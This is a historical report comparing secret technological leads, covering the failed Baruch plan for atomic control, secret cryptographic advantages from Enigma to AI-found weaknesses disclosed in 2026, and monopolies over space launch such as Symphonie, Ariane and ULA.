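Fox's chapter was part of *Atomic Power and World Order* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a draft book that scholars at Yale circulated in February. Another chapter similarly concluded that the United States could not trade its monopoly for immediate, solid guarantees against future atomic danger; the monopoly gave it little more than some time to negotiate.

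Fox suggested that a second country might become more willing to accept controls once it had bombs of its own. Later history offers some support for this, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons in 1972. But that was 23 years after the first Soviet test, and the two countries had built thousands of weapons in the meantime. Fox was also probably wrong to assume that the Soviet Union felt safe while only the United States had bombs, since Stalin was spending enormous sums to end the American monopoly.

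### Four explanations for the failure

One explanation is that the Americans were not sincere. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, when he came to believe that concessions would not moderate Soviet policy. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By then the government was negotiating mainly so it could blame the Soviet Union for the failure.

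The consultants who wrote the original plan do seem to have sincerely wanted international control, and the idea had some support in the military. In a top-secret memorandum, which could hardly have been meant as propaganda, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) advised making every effort to find a workable system, since American cities were good targets and the country's lead would fade. But they also advised against hurrying, and they wanted safeguards in place before the United States shared any specialised technical information. They thought a rival would need five to seven years to build a bomb with foreign help and 15 to 20 without it, so waiting for better terms seemed safe.

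Stalin's determination to have a bomb is a stronger explanation. He had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. They quote Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This evidence is limited, because Gromyko was speaking forty years later and the United States never made Stalin a better offer. But Stalin's own proposal would have disarmed the United States within three months while doing little to stop secret Soviet work, which suggests that he was not looking for a fair exchange either.

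Fear of inspection would have made an agreement difficult even for a more flexible Soviet leader. American planners did not know where many of their targets were, and they would have learned this from a survey of Soviet mines and factories. Foreign inspectors might also have weakened Stalin's control over his own people. The Soviet government expected Americans to dominate the Authority, as they and their allies already dominated the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have reassured the Americans without revealing enough to threaten the Soviet Union.

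The least important cause was probably that the United States kept making and testing bombs. On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, it exploded one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why Baruch's plan would let the Americans go on making bombs for most of the transition. The question was fair, and a pause would have made the American offer more believable. But rivalry between the army air forces and the navy was a major reason for the Bikini tests, and the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb throughout the talks.

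Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough for the plan to fail. They think it might have succeeded only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. This is probably right, though they acknowledge that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones. Small steps and a halt to bomb-making could have reduced the commitment problem, but they would not have changed the mind of a leader who wanted a bomb regardless.

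### Radical proposals, secrecy, experts and the public

Zaidi and Dafoe were more surprised by how far the plan got than by its failure. The United States had the world's most powerful weapon, yet it formally proposed to hand its atomic factories to an international body. They think governments take such radical proposals seriously when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as it did after two world wars. However, some of the support was shallow. Many officials backed the plan because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviet Union to be blamed for rejecting it.

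Secrecy made good decisions harder. Groves won arguments by implying that his opponents lacked the facts, and his belief in a long monopoly influenced Truman. Scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner could not explain why in public. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada turned many Americans against sharing anything. If American leaders had expected to lose the monopoly in 1949, they would have had more reason to bargain in 1946, though some might also have had more reason to consider war.

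Zaidi and Dafoe want technical experts to have a central role in such negotiations. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked, and they could not have designed the Authority without him. But he was also the source of the mistaken hope for denaturing. Scientists had little influence after Truman appointed Baruch, and they spent much of 1946 campaigning over who should control atomic energy within the United States.

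American public opinion on the bomb was mixed. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share its secret, but 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one. In October, 67 percent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, while only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council. Public pressure pushed Truman to commit to international control before he had asked Stalin for anything in return. It also gave him a reason to choose Baruch, whose terms Congress was more likely to accept.

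### The McMahon Act

While Baruch was offering to share atomic knowledge with the world, Congress was preparing a law that would cut off even Britain. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill in December 1945 to put atomic energy under civilian control. After the spy scandal, senators rewrote its section on spreading information to restrict it instead. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. It prohibited exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it allowed penalties up to death for betraying atomic secrets.

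The law made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the defeat of Japan, unless both agreed to stop. But Roosevelt kept the agreement secret from most of his government, including Truman, who ignored it after he found out. In November 1945 Truman signed a statement supporting "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada, but the following April he told the British that it did not oblige the United States to help them build an atomic plant.

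Truman could reinterpret his own promise, and Congress could override one it had never seen. Stalin had even less reason than Britain to rely on American promises. Baruch had said that his offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so even if he and Truman were sincere, a later Congress could have refused to give up the bombs. An emulation project that promised to share its technology later would need a way to bind its future owners and government.

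The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. By then Britain had built its own atomic bombs and tested a hydrogen bomb, so its status as a nuclear power no longer depended on an American promise.

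## What did governments do with secret leads in cryptography?

Governments with secret leads in cryptography mostly used them to read other countries' messages, but they passed up many chances to act on what they read because acting could reveal the lead. When a government learns that a rival can read its messages, it changes its cipher and the rival's lead ends. The American atomic monopoly, by contrast, was useful partly because everyone knew about it.

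A lead in protecting messages has a different drawback, because an encryption method is most useful when many people adopt it, and a government cannot spread a method widely and keep it secret.

### Reading Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Each key press sent a current through wired wheels, called rotors, which replaced the letter with another. The rotors moved with each press, so the replacement kept changing. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring in December 1932 and read many German messages until Germany improved the machine in 1938. They gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, read German air force messages regularly from May 1940 and naval ones from 1941.

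The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra and restricted access to it. Special units at the main headquarters showed each message to a short list of commanders and then destroyed it. Commanders could not normally attack a target if Ultra was the only possible source of the information. When a decrypted message gave the route of a supply convoy to North Africa, the British first sent a reconnaissance plane within sight of the ships' crews, so that the enemy would blame the plane for the attack.

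The Allies missed some opportunities because of these rules, but the most famous example is probably false. Most historians reject the popular story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 rather than reveal that he could read Enigma, because the decrypted messages had not clearly identified Coventry as the target in time.

The German navy investigated its submarine losses several times, but always concluded that Enigma was safe and blamed spies and radar. Partly as a precaution, it added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months. A mild suspicion was therefore enough to interrupt Britain's lead. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted messages to Moscow, but this did no such harm because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and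 had no reason to warn it.

About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by the end of the war, and the secret lasted another 29 years. Books in Polish and French revealed parts of it in 1967 and 1973. The British public learned of it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra, published a memoir. Britain had kept quiet mainly so that it could go on reading the messages of other countries that still used rotor machines. Officials also worried in 1945 that Germans would say they had not been fairly beaten. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and later the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that estimate, but few historians doubt that the lead was valuable.

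### Crypto AG

In June 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for $5.75 million. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, helped design the machines. Their ciphers looked strong but had hidden patterns that let the NSA find a key far faster than by trying every possible key.

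More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. In the 1980s, these machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the Americans could read the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo. They also passed information from Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. An internal CIA history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". However, the Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never trusted the company enough to buy from it, so the lead was weakest against them.

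Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, and good engineers were a constant danger to the secret. In the late 1970s, one engineer designed a cipher that the NSA could not break. About 50 machines left the factory before the managers stopped production, and they sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

Using the intelligence in public also risked exposing its source. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub in enough detail to make Iran suspicious of its own machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months. The BND sold its share to the CIA the following year because it feared exposure.

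The operation continued even after customers became suspicious. Argentina had doubts after the Falklands War, but a company representative persuaded it that the problem was an old speech scrambler, and it kept buying. Many customers stayed even after *The Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. Replacing a country's cipher equipment is expensive, and few governments could judge the ciphers for themselves. The CIA sold off the company in 2018. *The Washington Post* and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, revealed the full story in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase.

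### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, discovered public-key cryptography first but made little use of it. By the late 1960s the British armed forces faced the cost of delivering enormous numbers of secret keys for their ciphers. In January 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed that people did not logically need to share a key in advance to communicate secretly, but he had no practical way to avoid it.

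Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in November 1973. The receiver chooses two prime numbers and publishes only their product. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The receiver recovers the 2 by raising 8 to the 7th power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

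Finding the 7 requires the two primes. The receiver subtracts 1 from each to get 2 and 10, whose lowest common multiple is 10, then finds a number that, when multiplied by 33 and divided by 10, leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to split the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a tapped line.

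Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, along with Williamson's method, in November 1976. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a more general version of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ therefore led by almost seven years on the idea and by about three and a half on a practical encryption system.

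GCHQ told the NSA but put the discovery to little use. Computers in the early 1970s did the arithmetic too slowly, and soldiers and diplomats already had an expensive but working system for delivering keys. Williamson also distrusted the idea because it was so new that someone might easily find a flaw. Secrecy made these problems worse because no outsider could test the methods, build faster hardware for them or think of new uses. The academics soon saw that the same mathematics could produce digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. GCHQ seems to have missed this use, which later became essential to online commerce.

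GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the secret had been worthless for 20 years, and disclosing it earned the agency some credit and did it no harm.

### The DES cipher

In the 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for businesses and its own unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, the NSA reviewed it, and the government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outside researchers distrusted it because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the S-boxes, the tables that replace one group of bits with another. They also worried that the 56-bit key was short enough for the NSA to find by trying every possibility.

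The reason for the tables became clear after 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear much more often than chance would predict, and these reveal parts of the key. Biham and Shamir could break FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, with a few thousand messages. Against DES they needed about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, which made the attack impractical. Even small changes to the tables made DES much weaker.

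In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept this secret after discussions with the NSA. Explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its advantage over other countries. The lead lasted about 16 years, until Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack.

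According to one of the NSA's declassified histories, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables in DES but tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits made a search 256 times easier. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Few organisations other than a large government would have built one.

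The NSA had removed a weakness in DES that any good mathematician might exploit, but left one that took a great deal of money to exploit. This protected American banks from most attackers without shutting out the NSA, but only while computing stayed expensive. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

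### Export controls

By the 1990s strong encryption was public knowledge, but the United States still tried to keep it from foreigners by controlling exports. The law treated encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

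U.S. export controls could not stop people from sharing encryption software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters also exported the program legally by printing its source code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales to foreign ones with no gain in secrecy, and the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

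The policy also left weaknesses in American systems. Many websites continued to support the short export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### The discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies held the new secret leads, which concerned both the cryptography that protects the internet today and its planned replacement. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a more compact public-key system. So the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, published "post-quantum" replacements in 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

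An unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found a set of results about lattices. Anthropic gave them to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one of the four papers describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

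The attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps it needs grows unusually slowly as the problem gets larger. When the problem size n doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The real attack needs many more steps than this simple formula gives. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) was a new panel that included the cryptographers Anthropic had consulted. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The stronger versions of the standards also add more blocks to the lattice while keeping n at 256, so an attacker gains little from a method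 whose steps grow slowly with n.

The panel expected other researchers to improve the attack but advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards. It asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a system that survives a serious attempt to break it deserves more trust. NIST (2026) also assessed Anthropic's results and said it remained confident in its standards.

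The companies handled another set of discoveries very differently. On 2 December three American agencies, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the affected systems. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

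Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then issued a joint statement saying that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries weaken the affected systems or break them completely.

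### How a warning gives away part of a secret

Experts began guessing the answer within hours of the first announcement. The NSA had told operators of classified networks to look for several kinds of cryptography, including every elliptic curve except two large ones. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda pointed out that this list included the 256-bit curves that protect much of the web but omitted RSA. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The attack probably ran on ordinary computers, since the agencies had not mentioned any advance in quantum computers.

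Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed systems as broken. However, Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, later heard from a source he considered reliable that researchers had broken P-256, the most common curve in the NSA's former standard. Cryptographers call a system broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

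Valsorda's reading is unconfirmed but seems more likely than not, given Schneier's source. If it is right, the warning revealed to foreign codebreakers which problem to work on. Silence also left room for rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, which spread for two weeks before Anthropic published its lattice papers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces some of them to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

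### Why some holders exploited their leads and others gave warning

The holders' choices depended first on whose messages were at risk. The table compares the secret ways of attacking ciphers.

| Secret | Did the holder's own side rely on the weak system? | What the holder did |
|---|---|---|
| Enigma, 1940 to 1945 | No | Read messages and hid the source |
| Crypto AG, 1970 to 2018 | No, though some allies did | Sold more weak machines and read the messages |
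| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990 | It would have, without stronger tables | Strengthened DES and kept the attack secret |
| Lattice results, 2026 | Yes, but the attack is impractical | Published everything |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, 2026 | Yes | Warned users and withheld the method |

Britain lost nothing by leaving Enigma weak, since only Britain's enemies depended on it. American banks used DES and would have suffered if a foreign government had found the attack the NSA knew about. The NSA could protect them without telling anyone because it reviewed the cipher before they adopted it. Nobody could secretly fix the cryptography already running in billions of devices in 2026. The devices' owners had to replace it themselves, so someone had to tell them it was urgent.

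Holders of a secret also had to consider how soon a rival might find the same thing. In 1974 few people outside governments worked on ciphers, so IBM and the NSA could reasonably expect their secret to last for years. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They warned in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop such work, but he thinks this will help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. A codebreaking agency gains little from hiding a weakness that its enemies will soon find too, especially when its own country has more to lose.

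Because repairs take time, the companies gave a warning but withheld the method. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. If the companies had published a practical attack in December 2026, criminals and foreign governments could have used it long before most users were safe. Publishing the lattice attack carried no such risk and allowed other researchers to check it.

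Even quick repairs cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so it worries about adversaries storing encrypted messages now and decrypting them decades later. A secret attack on current cryptography would therefore keep some value after everyone had moved to other systems, which gives an intelligence agency a reason to hide it even when the agency wants people to stop using the weak system.

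It also mattered who made the discovery. AI companies sell services that depend on secure communications, and they have no need to read foreign messages, whereas the NSA must both break codes and protect them. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a cryptographer who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare". The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical attacks. If the NSA had made the 2026 discoveries alone, it might well have said nothing.

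### Leads that may still be secret

Some people suspect that the NSA discovered the weakness first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum cryptography. The NSA cited progress in quantum computing, but at the same time it put RSA back on the list, which a quantum computer would also break. Wang thinks the agency already knew that 256-bit curves were weak and was confident that larger ones were safe.

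This evidence is thin. The NSA said it had restored RSA because old equipment was staying in use longer than expected, and telling suppliers not to pay for two changes in a row is reasonable. Wang also cites the agency's past opposition to hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, as a sign that it knew the curves were weak. But the new guidance allows a hybrid that uses a 256-bit curve, which Valsorda takes as support for the NSA's original explanation that it disliked hybrids because they were complicated.

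The NSA's records could settle the question, but they are classified. Soghoian notes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Crypto AG is only a partial exception, because the NSA had helped weaken the ciphers it broke.

The known cases all became public after they had lost most of their value. Britain let Winterbotham publish three decades after the war, the CIA had sold Crypto AG before its role became public, and GCHQ and IBM disclosed their work only after academics had rediscovered it. Leads that still work are mostly missing from the record, so the known cases probably make secret leads look shorter-lived than they usually are. They may also exaggerate how often rediscovery ends a lead, because rediscovery is one of the main reasons leads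 become public. They could also make secret leads look more useful than they usually are, since agencies have little reason to reveal secret discoveries that never led to anything.

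## How have holders of a space-launch monopoly treated customers and rivals?

Countries and companies that controlled access to orbit have mostly sold launches, even to competitors. When they refused, or attached conditions that spoiled a customer's plans, they gave the customer a reason to pay for another rocket. Because a launch provider keeps control of its rocket, customers learn little about how to build one.

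For a few months, the Soviet Union was the only country that could put anything in orbit. Later monopolies each covered only one kind of customer or cargo.

| Holder | What only it could do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Put a satellite in orbit | 1957 to 1958, about 4 months |
| United States | Launch the West's commercial communications satellites | 1965 to 1979, almost 15 years |
| United Launch Alliance | Launch the American military's large satellites | 2006 to 2015, about 8½ years |
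| Russia | Carry astronauts to the International Space Station | 2011 to 2020, almost 9 years |

SpaceX, the largest launch company today, dominates the market without being the only supplier.

### The Soviet lead

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The gap was short because the Americans already had a suitable rocket, a modified army missile. They had given the job to the navy's Vanguard project, but its first attempt blew up on the launch pad in December. The army then launched Explorer 1.

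The Soviet Union's four-month launch monopoly was too short for it to sell launches or obstruct anyone else's. It gained prestige, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used Sputnik's success to exaggerate his missile strength. This backfired because alarmed Americans created NASA, their civilian space agency, and spent much more on missiles and science. Sputnik had also flown over other countries without permission, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to object when American spy satellites began crossing its territory in 1960.

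### The Symphonie satellites

In June 1967, France and West Germany merged their plans for communications satellites into a joint project called Symphonie. They wanted two satellites over the Atlantic, each able to relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls between Europe, Africa and the Americas. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the budget grew from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, but France was determined to continue.

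Symphonie threatened Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run a single global satellite network. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, started with 61 percent of the vote, managed the network and could block any decision. American firms won most of the contracts. The United States feared that regional networks would take Intelsat's traffic. Intelsat had to pay its own way, while governments could subsidise Symphonie.

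France could launch small satellites, but only the United States and the Soviet Union had rockets that could put a communications satellite in the high orbit where it stays above one point on the equator. In September 1965, President Lyndon Johnson told government agencies not to help other countries build communications satellites for use outside Intelsat's rules. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, added in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* that officials should keep the policy under review. Johnson relaxed it slightly in 1967.

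In 1968, the directors of Symphonie, a French-German satellite project, asked NASA for two launches. NASA agreed to sell them if both sides accepted that the satellites were experimental, which meant they could carry demonstrations but no regular commercial or government traffic (Venditti 2019, *Europeanization of Space*). The French and Germans took the reply as a refusal and planned instead to use Europa II, a rocket several European countries were building together.

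American suspicions were reasonable. The CIA noted that French officials who called Symphonie an experiment had privately described it as the first stage of a working system. France wanted to use it to connect French-speaking Africa.

The United States also worried about setting a precedent when Canada wanted a satellite launched. One memorandum in the National Archives warned that if the satellite was wholly independent of Intelsat, the United States would have no way to refuse the Europeans. Another predicted that France would immediately ask for a launch for the Symphonie satellite, and that relaxing the policy would help Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's rival network. The United States launched Canada's satellite in 1972, under an Intelsat agreement that treated domestic systems more leniently than regional ones.

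NASA invited Europe to help build the space shuttle, partly in the hope that Europe would then have no money left for its own rocket. An American official in the talks thought this would also serve Comsat and Intelsat, according to a document published by the State Department. The Europeans asked for guaranteed launches in return. In October 1970, the United States offered to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds majority. Four months later, after pressure from Comsat and American aerospace firms, the United States demanded a two-thirds majority in favour. Europe would have needed the support of 52 of the 77 members, instead of the 26 that had seemed enough to prevent a veto. In 1972, the United States also refused to support a European network that covered North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

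The Europa II rocket exploded on its first flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The directors of Symphonie, a French-German communications satellite project, asked the Soviet Union for a launch, but it could not offer one before 1976. France and West Germany accepted the American terms in *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974), an agreement the three governments made by exchanging notes in June. The two countries confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if that changed. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes how the terms confined the satellites to experimental and humanitarian work.

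### Did the American conditions cause Ariane?

Symphonie never competed with Intelsat, but by the time it flew, Europe was building Ariane, a rocket that could launch such satellites without American permission. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency CNES, later argued that France could never have won approval for Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. Frédéric d'Allest, Ariane's first project manager, called the American terms a humiliation.

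But France was planning rockets before the dispute. It launched its first satellite in 1965 on its own small rocket, Diamant, which succeeded in 10 of its 12 launches over the next decade, according to a French article translated by the CIA. European governments agreed in 1962 to build a larger rocket together, and in 1966, two years before NASA's reply about Symphonie, they decided to upgrade it to reach the high orbit that communications satellites need. President Charles de Gaulle was also building nuclear missiles, so France had military reasons to keep its rocket engineers employed.

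France started work on Ariane because Europa had failed. GPS Daily's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* (2014) reports that CNES set up a design team in March 1972, four months after the Europa II explosion. That December, France offered to pay most of the cost and bear the risk of overruns if its partners paid 40 percent.

American policy mattered more to the partners. Britain had argued since 1966 that buying American launches would be cheaper, and West Germany became more interested in working with NASA after Europa II exploded. The governments struck a bargain in July 1973. France got its rocket, West Germany got Spacelab (a laboratory that would fly inside the shuttle), and Britain got a satellite for communicating with ships. NASA's 15 August deadline for joining Spacelab had forced the ministers to decide. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the talks, later thanked God that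 the Americans had been so selfish.

The American conditions therefore helped France persuade other countries to pay for a rocket, though they did not give France the idea of building one. Lebeau probably overstates their importance, since Spacelab and the ship satellite also helped win votes. However, American officials also thought the conditions mattered. In a 1974 memorandum to President Richard Nixon, quoted by Venditti, they suggested that a more generous launch policy might reduce European interest in Ariane and possibly lead to its cancellation. By then, Europe had been committed to Ariane for a year.

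### Ariane after the Challenger accident

The United States did not take Ariane seriously at first because it expected the shuttle to make ordinary rockets obsolete. NASA sold shuttle launches for much less than they cost and planned to stop using other rockets. *Ariane*, a 1985 paper on the rocket, lists that plan among Europe's reasons for building its own rocket. Two of Ariane's first five flights failed. The sixth succeeded, and European officials admitted in June 1983 that another failure would have ended their challenge to the shuttle (Echikson, 1983, *Satellite launch gives lift to Europe's space agency*).

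On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the other shuttles for 32 months, and in August President Ronald Reagan announced that they would no longer launch commercial satellites. Two other American rockets, Titan and Delta, also failed that spring. Arianespace, which sold launches on the Ariane rocket, could not benefit immediately because Ariane failed in May and did not fly again until September 1987. But a more powerful Ariane followed in 1988, and by 1996 Arianespace had about 60 percent of the commercial market, according to The Independent's *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad*.

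Ariane gained some of its early support because the United States tried to control European satellites, but most of its customers came because the United States had decided to depend on the shuttle. If the Challenger accident had not happened, cheap shuttle launches might have kept Ariane small.

### United Launch Alliance

In December 2006, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only firms that launched the American military's large satellites, merged their rocket businesses into a joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). Few commercial customers had bought their rockets, and the Pentagon wanted to keep both types in case one failed. The Federal Trade Commission thought the merger would harm competition but allowed it because the Pentagon said it would improve national security.

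ULA was very reliable and very expensive. The government paid it about $1 billion a year to keep its staff and launch sites ready, on top of the price of each launch. In 2014, Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, told the Senate that the air force was paying ULA more than $380 million per launch, while SpaceX would charge less than $100 million. ULA put its average price at about $225 million. The two estimates of ULA's price probably differed because the companies treated the annual payment differently, but SpaceX's price was much lower than either.

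NASA had helped create this competitor. It began paying SpaceX to develop a rocket and cargo capsule in 2006, the year of the merger, and in 2008 it bought 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. The air force was slower to change. In late 2013 it committed to buying 36 rocket boosters from ULA without competition, and SpaceX sued the following April. They settled in January 2015, when the air force agreed to open more launches to competition. In May it approved SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military satellites. SpaceX won its first competitive contract in 2016, to launch a GPS navigation satellite for about $83 million. An air force general said this was 40 percent less than the government had expected to pay. ULA laid off about a quarter of its staff and cut its prices.

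The military soon came to depend on SpaceX instead. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The government has tried to avoid another monopoly by dividing its future orders. In April 2025 it assigned 28 missions to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and 7 to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.

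### Russia as a supplier

Russia had its own monopoly after NASA retired the shuttle in July 2011. Until SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020, Americans could reach the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz. Russia kept selling them seats even after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, but by 2020 a seat cost about $90 million, roughly four times the 2006 price.

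Russia handled its rocket engines less carefully. One of ULA's two main rockets, the Atlas V, used Russian engines that were so good and cheap that the United States had never built an equivalent. In May 2014, Russia's deputy prime minister threatened to stop selling them for military launches. Deliveries continued, but the threat led Congress to fund an American replacement and limit further purchases, and Russia lost its best customer.

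In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, a satellite internet company, unless OneWeb promised that no military would use them and the British government sold its stake. OneWeb rejected the terms, and Russia kept the satellites. Within three weeks OneWeb had arranged to launch with SpaceX instead, even though SpaceX's own internet network, Starlink, was OneWeb's main competitor.

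### SpaceX's dominance

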